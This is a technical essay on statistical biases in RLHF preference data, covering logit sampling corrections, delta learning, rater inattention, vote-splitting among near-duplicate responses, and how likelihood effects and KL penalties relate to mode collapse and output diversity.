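Usually, a developer samples two chatbot responses to a prompt, and a rater picks one. Probable responses appear in more comparisons, but this doesn't by itself raise or lower their scores. The chance of showing a particular pair is the same whichever response wins, so it cancels out of the log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the developer doesn't need to adjust for the sampling.

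The general condition comes from McFadden's 1978 paper *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*. A household chooses among thousands of dwellings, too many to include in a statistical analysis. McFadden proved that if choices follow a logit model, a researcher can estimate it from the chosen dwelling and a small sample of the others. The analysis needs no correction if the researcher would have been equally likely to draw the same set had the household chosen any other dwelling in it.

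This guarantee depends on the choice model being right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates, the best-fitting scores also depend on which pairs the developer compared and how often.

### Pairing a preferred text with a model's sample

Some methods skip the judging. SPIN, for example, always labels an expert's demonstration as preferred over the model's own sample. The probability of drawing a pair then depends on which text is preferred, so it no longer cancels out.

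Suppose the preferred text comes from a logit choice among all possible responses, so that text $i$ with utility $V_i$ comes up with a probability proportional to $e^{V_i}$. The developer draws the rejected text from a model $q$. A pair containing $i$ and $j$ can arise with $i$ preferred, which has a probability proportional to $e^{V_i}q(j)$, or with $j$ preferred, which has a probability proportional to $e^{V_j}q(i)$. The log-odds that $i$ is the preferred text are therefore

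$$\log\frac{e^{V_i}\,q(j)}{e^{V_j}\,q(i)}=\big(V_i-\log q(i)\big)-\big(V_j-\log q(j)\big)$$

A reward model that fits these labels learns utility minus $\log q$. In McFadden's general result, the researcher keeps the sampling probabilities out of the score by adding to each option's utility, during estimation, the logarithm of the chance of drawing the set.

Suppose two texts have equal utility, but the model $q$ gives one a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.005. Experts write the preferred responses and produce both texts equally often, while the model writes the rejected responses and produces the likelier text four times as often. In pairs containing both, the likelier text is therefore preferred only 20% of the time. Its learned score is too low relative to the other's by $\log 4$, or 1.39, whereas typicality bias would make it too high.

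Utility here is the logarithm of how often experts write the text, plus a constant, so it is very low for any particular long response. For such a response, $\log q$ can also be hundreds below zero, but the two terms offset each other, so the score need not be off by that much. If the model imitated the experts perfectly, the terms would cancel and every response would get the same score. The reward model therefore learns where experts and the model differ. It can learn to penalise the model's clichés, but it doesn't reward a correct answer that experts and the model write equally often.

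A developer could correct this by training the reward model to fit $r-\log q$ to the labels, then using $r$ alone as the score. The probabilities are easy to compute if the rejected texts come from the developer's own model. The correction is established in economics, but using it for reward models is still a proposal.

DPO already makes an equivalent correction in one case. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the rejected texts come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model reproduces the distribution of the preferred texts. The learned reward contains $-\log q$, but DPO's formula multiplies by the reference probability, which here is $q$, so the two cancel. With a different $\beta$ or a different source of rejected texts, the two terms generally don't cancel.

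Two other papers find the same dependence on rejected text. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows that when preferred texts are sampled from the reference model, the odds of the label depend on the ratio between that model's probabilities and those of the model that wrote the rejected texts. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) shows that DPO is equivalent to a known method for learning a distribution by distinguishing real data from noise, with the rejected text as the noise. It uses this connection to design better ways of sampling rejected texts, which isn't the same as removing $\log q$ from a reward model's score.

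### Pairs from two fixed generators

A developer can also avoid judging by having a large model write every preferred response and a small model every rejected one. The idea, known as delta learning, is that the larger model's responses are usually better, so its size can replace a judge. By the same derivation, a reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would learn

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(y)-\log p_{\text{small}}(y)$$

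This score measures how characteristic a response is of the large model compared with the small one. Quality or a stylistic habit raises the score only if it helps to tell the two models apart.

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed how easily such habits reveal the label. Suppose the large model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the small model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature, and tossed a coin when it didn't distinguish the responses, would identify the preferred one with probability

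$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%. The overall shares may match even if the large model uses more headings than the small one in maths and fewer in code. A model that recognises the topic can still exploit those differences.

Curci and colleagues tested this by using pairs of models to generate new responses to the prompts in an existing preference dataset. In the original dataset, the responses came from many models and an AI judged them. The table shows how often the preferred response was longer, and the median difference in length.

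| Preferred / rejected | Preferred response longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, many models | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B / Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

Length alone would identify the preferred response in more than 80% of the Qwen and Gemma pairs. It helps little with the OLMo pairs, but style helps more. The researchers trained a simple classifier on features such as bold text and hash marks in maths solutions, leaving out length. For one OLMo pair, it ranked a random preferred solution above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, included as an extreme case, the figure was 100%.

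A small OLMo model gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks when trained on the original dataset, but lost 0.1 points on average with the single-pair datasets. Across the models Curci and colleagues trained, accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses was about 27% higher on single-pair data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks. They interpret this as models exploiting surface features instead of learning what makes a response good.

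That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one also differ greatly in quality, which could make their responses easier to tell apart. The researchers didn't remove the style differences and retrain, because the relevant features vary too much between topics. Instead, they drew responses from nine models and used benchmark results, not a judge, to decide which model's response was preferred. This improved the average result for three of the four models they trained, raising Gemma 2 2B's gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the results didn't match those from the judged dataset.

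The study didn't measure likelihood. The formula predicts that scores rise with likelihood under the large generator and fall with likelihood under the small one, so the apparent effect of likelihood under a third base model could be positive or negative.

### When raters don't read both responses

Even when pairs are well constructed, a rater may not read both responses. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and a rater reads A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.75, independently. A rater who reads only one response picks it, and a rater who reads both or neither is equally likely to pick either. Adding up the four cases with Manski's formula gives A a 60% chance of being picked.

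| What the rater reads | Probability | A's chance of winning | Contribution to A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7125 | 0.5 | 0.356 |
| Only A | 0.2375 | 1 | 0.238 |
| Only B | 0.0375 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.600 |

A wins 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward 0.41 higher than B's, although the two responses are equally good. If A's per-token log-likelihood were also 0.5 higher, a regression would give an $\alpha$ of 0.81, more than the HelpSteer estimate, even though the raters don't prefer likely text. If B were the likelier response, $\alpha$ would be negative. A familiar opening might lead raters to read on or to stop early.

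The distortion also depends on how good the responses are, so a single constant can't remove it. If B is really one point better, it wins 73% of the time among raters who read both, but only 56% overall, which reduces its lead in the learned reward to 0.26. If A is really one point better, its learned lead grows to 1.18. Inattention therefore adds 0.74 to A's relative score in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

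Treating each response as either read or unread is a simplification, since raters often skim. Xing adapts the model of costly attention from the previous section to allow for this, making the log-odds of a choice equal to

$$\eta+b\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a careful rater would see, $b$ is how strongly the actual rater responds to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. A win rate near 50% can then mean that two responses are nearly equal, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

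If attention varies between pairs, the learned ranking can be wrong even when most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose X is one point better than Y, and Y is one point better than Z. X's advantages are subtle, so raters respond to only a tenth of the difference in any comparison involving X, but they respond fully when comparing Y with Z. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the expected results are:

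| Pair | Wins for the better response |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 525 for X |
| X against Z | 550 for X |
| Y against Z | 731 for Y |

X beats both other responses head-to-head but has only 1,075 wins in total, while Y has 1,206. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks by total wins, so it puts Y first, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

A sign of this problem is that the log-odds don't add up. Under a single score, X's lead over Z must equal its lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z, but here X's lead over Z is 0.2 and the sum is 1.1. Xing found mismatches of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes, larger than chance would explain, so one score per chatbot can't fully describe those votes. Attention isn't the only possible reason, since voters with different tastes or prompts could produce the same pattern.

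The test can also miss a bias completely. If raters favor every familiar-looking response by the same amount, the log-odds still add up and the bias becomes part of the learned reward. A likelihood effect has this form, so consistent scores are no evidence against one. Xing proves more generally that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

### Telling attention from preference

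Economists usually separate attention from preference by using variables that affect only one of them, as Wang did in the study of Mechanical Turk workers. A researcher could hide part of a randomly chosen response behind a "show more" button, which would change how many raters read it but not how good it is. Adding a factual error to the hidden part would lower the response's quality without changing how many raters click. In the example, making raters answer a question about each response before voting should lower A's win rate from 60% to 50%.

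It is hard to find variables that affect only which options people consider or only which they prefer. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that advertising may make a product more appealing as well as better known, and a rater who resents the extra click may similarly like the response less. One kind of variable is sometimes enough. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) proves that insurance prices can reveal how risk-averse customers are, if prices change the value of each policy but not which policies customers consider. The proof also requires customers' rankings of policies to change in an orderly way as they become more risk-averse. Preferences over text vary in too many ways for that assumption to carry over easily.

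Another approach is to vary which options people see. If people choose from every possible subset, and each option has its own independent chance of being noticed, researchers can infer both attention and preferences from the choices. With two responses, raters would also see A and B separately and could reject either one. If everyone who reads a response finds it acceptable, and nobody accepts one unread, raters would accept A 95% of the time and B 75%, which are the rates at which they read each response.

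*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows that three or more choices by the same person can also reveal a hidden set of options, provided the set stays the same and there are few enough possible sets. In data on breakfast cereal purchases, ignoring the hidden sets biased estimates of how shoppers respond to prices. Raters are a harder case because someone who skips a response once may read it the next time.

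Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method relies on a symmetry in ordinary choice models and needs no special variables or data on what people considered. When raters compare two responses, making one worse should change the win rate as much as making the other better by the same amount, because only the difference between them matters. The symmetry fails if raters always read the left response but read the right one only when the left one disappoints them.

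For example, suppose the two responses are equally good and half of the raters read both, so the right-hand response wins 25% of the time. Improving it by one point raises this to 37%, because only half of the raters notice. Suppose instead that the left-hand response gets one point worse, which prompts more raters to read on. If 70% now read both, the right-hand response wins 51% of the time. The difference between 37% and 51% comes from the change in attention.

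In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had participants choose from known subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices, their method accurately recovered how often each good had been available. But the method works only if attention depends on what the options are like. With fixed reading probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75, improving B has the same effect as worsening A, so the example would pass the test despite its false reward gap. Text also lacks a common unit like price, so it is hard to worsen one response by exactly as much as the other is improved.

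### What can preference data show without these tests?

These methods come from studies of consumers, and using them on raters' comparisons is only a proposal. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets typically contain prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps. They typically don't record what the raters read. Timestamps might still be useful if they show how long each decision took. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times carried information that single choices didn't about the size of a difference.

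Without data on attention, a researcher may be able to identify only a range of possible preferences. Economists call this partial identification, which Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes as finding every value consistent with the data and the assumptions. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that people consider at least a minimum number of options. In data on car insurance, they found that households' choices can be explained only if more than three in four households considered just some of the available deductibles.

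If every rater might have read only one response in a pair, the labels can't be used to infer preferences. They become informative if the researcher can establish a minimum share of raters who read both. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons and at most 30% of raters failed to read both responses. Those raters might all have voted differently after reading both, so A's true win rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. If at most 5% failed to read both, the range narrows to between 55% and 65%, which is enough to show that raters prefer A.

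The closest thing to attention data in actual reward models is predicted eye movement. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's predictions of how long people look at each word and spreads each one over neighbouring words, because readers also take in text around the point they are looking at. On one preference dataset, compared with using the predictions unchanged, this raised accuracy from 68–69% to about 75% in one design and by less than 2 points in another.

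Giving a reward model predictions of what people read doesn't remove the effect of inattention. The predictions come from the text alone, so they can't show whether a particular rater skipped a particular response. The reward model is also still trained to predict the raters' choices. If those choices favour whatever people tend to read, better predictions of reading could help the model reproduce that bias.

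In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out unreliable raters by removing the most inconsistent annotators. The majority's judgement of whether a response was harmful then flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inattention is only one possible cause of inconsistency, though, and some majorities may have flipped only because fewer annotators remained. The filter also would not remove a rater who consistently skips long answers.

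### Letting raters reject every response

An ordinary comparison also doesn't show whether either response is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option, which lets the rater reject everything on offer. They fix its reward at zero, so the probability of choosing response $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

A positive reward means that raters are more likely to choose the response than to reject it, so a system can decline to answer when every candidate scores below zero. In a test on film-review sentiment, this let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than always choosing the highest-scoring candidate. Raters for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could give a similar signal by marking both responses as invalid, but its developers discarded those comparisons before training.

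Developers also have to keep rejections at their natural frequency. Suppose raters reject both responses 60% of the time and choose each one 20% of the time, and a developer resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common. Every response's reward then rises by $\log 3$, or 1.10, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from Manski and Lerman. As a result, some unacceptable responses score above zero.

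The outside option fixes the zero point of the scale but doesn't remove a likelihood effect. If raters favour familiar text, they will also find it acceptable more often. A rejection also doesn't show that the rater read both responses. A separate "I didn't read this" option would be more informative about attention, if raters used it honestly.

### Near-duplicates split the vote

The formula with the outside option, like every logit model, assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the other two. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, explain why this fails for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each wins half the time. If "feline" is added, the logit model predicts that "dog" will win only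 a third of the time, even though people still prefer dogs and cats equally.

Including near-duplicate responses in a comparison can reverse the learned preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer concise ones, and each rater picks the best of three nearly identical detailed answers and one concise answer. The votes for detail split evenly, so each detailed answer gets 20% and the concise one gets 40%. A logit model fitted to these votes gives the concise answer a reward 0.69 higher than each detailed answer, even though most raters prefer detail. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the reversal with one response from GPT-3.5, which tends to be concise, and three from GPT-4. The reward model scored GPT-3.5's responses higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's.

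Vote-splitting can also create a negative likelihood effect. When a developer samples several responses from one model, the model's most probable answers are likely to appear several times in slightly different words. An answer with three near-copies loses $\log 3$, or 1.10, relative to an equally popular answer that appears once. This penalty resembles the $-\log q$ term from pairing expert text with a model's samples, but it arises here even though raters judge every response.

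Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs, where there is no third response to split the vote. Full rankings also largely avoid it if the developer breaks them into all possible pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, because raters who like detail rank all three detailed answers above the concise one. The problem returns if the developer pairs only the best of the four with a random one of the others, a method that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines. In the example, the concise answer would then win two-thirds of its pairs with detailed answers.

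Tang and Feng (*Beyond Pairwise*, 2025) trained three chatbots on choices from sets of more than two responses and got better results than with standard pairwise methods. One of their two methods uses the logit model, so it still assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, and neither models which responses the rater considered.

The nested logit model in McFadden's 1978 paper addresses this problem by grouping similar options and including a parameter for how similar they are. In the pet example, the predicted share for "dog" is one third if "cat" and "feline" count as unrelated, 41% at a similarity of 0.5, and one half if they count as the same answer. The sampling correction also relies on the logit model, and Guevara and Ben-Akiva warn that the model's assumptions easily fail when there are many options, because some options share unmeasured features, as neighbouring homes do. The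 same grouping would address this weakness.

Applying nested logit to preference data is still only an idea, and the responses would need to be grouped carefully. Two long answers can be almost identical even though one contains a wrong number, and a model that treated them as the same answer would miss the most important difference between them.

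## What does a likelihood term in the reward do to the trained model?

A positive likelihood effect in the reward pushes the trained model further towards responses that are already probable under the reference model. At the strength estimated from human ratings, this hardly changes the odds between two long answers that are about equally predictable per token, but it could make a predictable style largely replace a less predictable one. This effect is only one possible cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained chatbots to give nearly the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even with an unbiased reward, and much of the narrowing happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

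### Sharpening the reference model

In the first section, the best policy multiplied each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Zhang and colleagues replace $r$ in that formula with quality, $q$, plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The likelihood term then becomes an extra power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

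The odds between two equally good answers are therefore the reference odds raised to the power $\gamma$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, for example, $\gamma$ is 2, and odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4. As $\gamma$ grows, the probability concentrates on the most probable of the equally good answers. A negative $\alpha$ would even out the odds, as long as $\gamma$ stayed between 0 and 1.

Likelihood acts as a tie-breaker here, so it matters most for requests like jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good. When answers differ in quality, the $\exp(q/\beta)$ term can outweigh likelihood.

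The derivation uses one model both as the reference in the KL penalty and as the measure of what raters find familiar. In practice the reference is usually a fine-tuned chatbot, while Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ with base models. With two separate models, the solution is

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\;\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}\,\exp(q/\beta)$$

The likelihood term still favours text to which the base model assigns high probability, but it doesn't always sharpen the reference model's distribution. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, the reference model favours A by 3 to 2, the base model favours B by 3 to 2, and $\alpha = \beta$. The two ratios cancel, so the trained model gives both answers the same probability.

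### How strong is the sharpening?

The formula needs an $\alpha$ that multiplies total log-likelihood, but the estimate of 0.57 from the HelpSteer ratings multiplies a per-token average. For responses that all have $m$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $m$, so the exponent should be

$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta m}$$

The table applies this conversion to Zhang and colleagues' estimate, which they don't do themselves, and assumes a $\beta$ of 0.05. It starts from two equally good answers to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

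| Length of both answers | $\gamma$ | Probability of the likelier answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 12.4 | 0.99 |
| 10 tokens | 2.14 | 0.70 |
| 200 tokens | 1.06 | 0.61 |

A calculation that ignores length suggests almost total collapse, but the converted figure for 200-token answers is barely different from the original 0.6. No single $\gamma$ applies to answers of different lengths, because shorter answers have a larger exponent.

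The likelihood effect can still be harmful when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Two 200-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by only 0.002 in per-token log-likelihood, so raters would find them almost equally familiar. The effect is much larger between styles. Suppose the reference model writes half its answers in a plain style that averages −1.2 per token and half in an inventive style that averages −1.7. Each inventive answer is far less probable, but there are far more of them, so the two styles can be equally common. At equal quality, the likelihood term gives plain answers a reward 0.285 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this multiplies their odds by $e^{5.7}$, or about 300, and the trained model uses the plain style 99.7% of the time. Answer length doesn't change this result because the bonus depends on the per-token average.

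Both calculations assume that the whole 0.57 is bias, that the reward model reproduces it on the same scale, and that training reaches the best policy exactly. None of these assumptions is likely to hold. But even if $\alpha$ were half as large, the plain style's share would be about 95%.

### Collapse with an unbiased reward

As the first section showed, the KL penalty lets the reference model influence the trained one even when the reward measures only quality. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that this can badly skew the trained model. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model's odds of giving one response rather than another are the reference model's odds times the odds that people prefer the first response. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time and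 tea the rest. The trained model then recommends tea only 14% of the time. If the reference model almost never recommends tea, the trained model will almost never recommend it either. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the model virtually ignores a minority preference.

To see whether this happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much less extreme. The researchers suspect that differences in response length are responsible.

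This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear, because a model could recommend tea and coffee equally often, in thousands of different wordings, and still give one particular sentence about coffee a much higher probability than one about tea.

The KL penalty also can't explain why the odds between two answers with the same reward would become more uneven. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that training leaves those odds as they were in the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't make the rarer answer relatively more likely. Sharpening predicts that a 60:40 split between equally rewarded answers becomes more uneven.

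But learned rewards rarely tie exactly, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also stresses that small differences in reward lead to exponentially large differences in probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of the two answers in the table for reasons unrelated to familiarity, which gives it a reward lead of 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.05, that answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9998. A modest majority with no typicality bias can therefore produce the collapse that typicality bias is meant to explain. With a KL penalty this weak, any consistent difference in reward can do the same, including one caused by an error in the reward model.

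*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself causes mode collapse, and that the KL penalty only limits it.

### Matching preferences instead of maximising reward

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that training maximises the average of $r-\log\pi$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r}$ and doesn't depend on the reference model. If 60% of people prefer tea, the model recommends tea 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues intend this method for questions without a single correct answer.

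Preference matching would keep a likelihood effect in the reward but wouldn't amplify it. If raters pick the likelier of two equally good answers 57% of the time, as in the first section's example, the trained model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other would also be 57 to 43.

The simple version failed on real text because it gives some probability to every possible string, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones. It left OPT-1.3B with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new rule only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. The reference model still determines which responses count as natural, but it no longer affects the relative probabilities of those responses.

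They measured success by how far the trained model's odds between pairs of responses were from the reward model's. This divergence fell by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. With $\beta$ at 0.1 instead of 1, the largest reduction for Llama was 13%. Llama's output became less varied despite the closer match. In the comparison behind the 29% figure, entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

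GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. They raise the reward of each good but improbable answer until the best policy gives it the same probability as a good, probable one. For the 60:40 pair, the rarer answer would need a bonus of $\beta\log 1.5$, or 0.02. They report that this increases diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

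### Where in training does diversity disappear?

Human typicality bias can directly affect a model only when the model learns from human preferences. If the model loses most of its diversity before that stage, the bias can't be the main cause of the loss, unless it enters indirectly through training text from models that already had preference training.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three training routes with public checkpoints. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

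| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate reasoning written by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and regained some diversity by training on more varied sources. DPO then reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little left. The measured change in diversity at each stage therefore depends on the stages before it.

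Human raters don't seem to have directly caused the loss at either stage. Think's DPO data came from delta learning, which needs no raters, and Instruct's data added pairs that GPT models judged. A likelihood effect in those judges could have contributed, and so could a typicality bias the teacher models picked up in their own training.

RL-Zero's training may not have changed the model much, so its 93% doesn't establish that reinforcement learning by itself is harmless. Its variants solved only 50% to 61% of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

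Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues excluded them by repeating the measurement on correct responses alone. About 83% of the drop remained for instructions with checkable requirements and 57% to 64% for mathematics, but only 38% and under 10% for two sets of programming problems. Only this remaining drop resembles the narrowing among equally good answers that the sharpening formula predicts. For short stories, diversity fell by 63%, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

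*Verbalized Sampling* reports a similar split. When Zhang and colleagues asked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 for poems, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT therefore accounts for about 25 of the 35 points lost. DPO still nearly halved the remaining diversity, so typicality bias could explain a substantial part of the loss at that stage.

The same pattern appears in a simpler task. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick options with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. For OLMo-2, the error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after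 instruction tuning that used SFT but no RLHF, so models can evidently become too predictable without any preference training.

But SFT doesn't always narrow a model. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chatbots on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two answers from the same model matched, and compared this with the rate for two people. Before training, three of the chatbots had match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. The fourth started close to the human rate, became too repetitive after a little training, and then recovered. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's match rate was typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. On programming problems, two models started out too varied and two too uniform, and both pairs moved towards the human level.

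They also prove that the gap between the model's and people's matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that fits varied data closely enough must therefore be about as varied as the data. By the same reasoning, a model that closely fits the writing of two teachers will be about as narrow as that writing, which could explain Think's large loss.

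Preference training can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's taste. *ECHO* (2026) traces one severe failure, the collapse of a model's vocabulary, to a shift in the network's internal state. Because the shift is the same for chosen and rejected responses, a loss based on the difference between them barely penalises it, and it can grow until one token outranks those the base model would have predicted. Penalising the shift prevented the collapse, even with three times the usual amount of training.

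### Does verbalized sampling reveal the cause?

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. With Tulu 3, it kept diversity after DPO at about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

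The argument for why it works starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most probable response. If the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a single joke, but if it asks for several jokes with probabilities, the response is a distribution over jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this distribution can match the base model's, but not that a trained model will produce one that does. In an encouraging example from their paper, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for naming each US state that were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text.

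The gains don't show that typicality bias caused the collapse, because the prompt should help whatever the cause. Even a model that always gives the same answer has to give different ones when the user asks for five. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced two places, while one request for a distribution produced 35.

A plain list is therefore the right comparison. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

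| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list accounts for nearly all the gain on jokes. Verbalized sampling adds more on poems and stories, but the probabilities may not be the reason. The published prompt also includes an instruction to sample at random from the full distribution or its unlikely tails, which is a fairly direct request for variety.

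Other researchers found that verbalized sampling had little advantage over asking for a list. On the task with stated probabilities, Jang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's average error from 0.52 to 0.03 whether they asked for a list of examples or for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because asking for all the answers worked about as well or better. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the valid ones when it was asked for all of them, but 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

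Restoring some of a trained model's layers to their state before fine-tuning also increased diversity in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling. This suggests that the prompt doesn't recover all the diversity that training removed, but it doesn't show which part of training removed the rest.

A direct test would be to train two models from the same checkpoint on the same pairs of responses, one with the original labels and one with labels adjusted to remove the likelihood effect. If typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse, the second model should keep noticeably more of its diversity among equally good answers.

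## Can one bias be removed without strengthening another?

One bias can sometimes be removed without strengthening another. Corrections for length or style usually reduce the bias they target, but researchers rarely measure what else changes in a chatbot trained on the corrected reward. In one experiment where they did, penalising length made a model much less accurate and slightly more confident. No published method appears to correct a trained reward model for likelihood directly, and subtracting likelihood from the reward could make odd text score better than good text.

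### Four places to correct a bias

A developer can try to correct a bias by changing the preference data, the reward model's training, the scores the trained reward model gives, or the chatbot's training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 published corrections, many of them for length.

In length balancing, the developer drops pairs from the data until longer responses win as often as they lose, for every size of length gap. On general questions, this left Singhal and colleagues' reward model barely better than guessing. On technical questions, it cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting chatbot beat the standard one in 57% of simulated comparisons. On conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the chatbot won only 44% of the comparisons.

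Reweighting pairs is less drastic than dropping them. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how each pair affects a reward model's errors on a benchmark and adjusts the pair's weight in training. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer, rose by 14.2 points. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy on the easier parts must have fallen. Results on some safety questions also got worse, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs.

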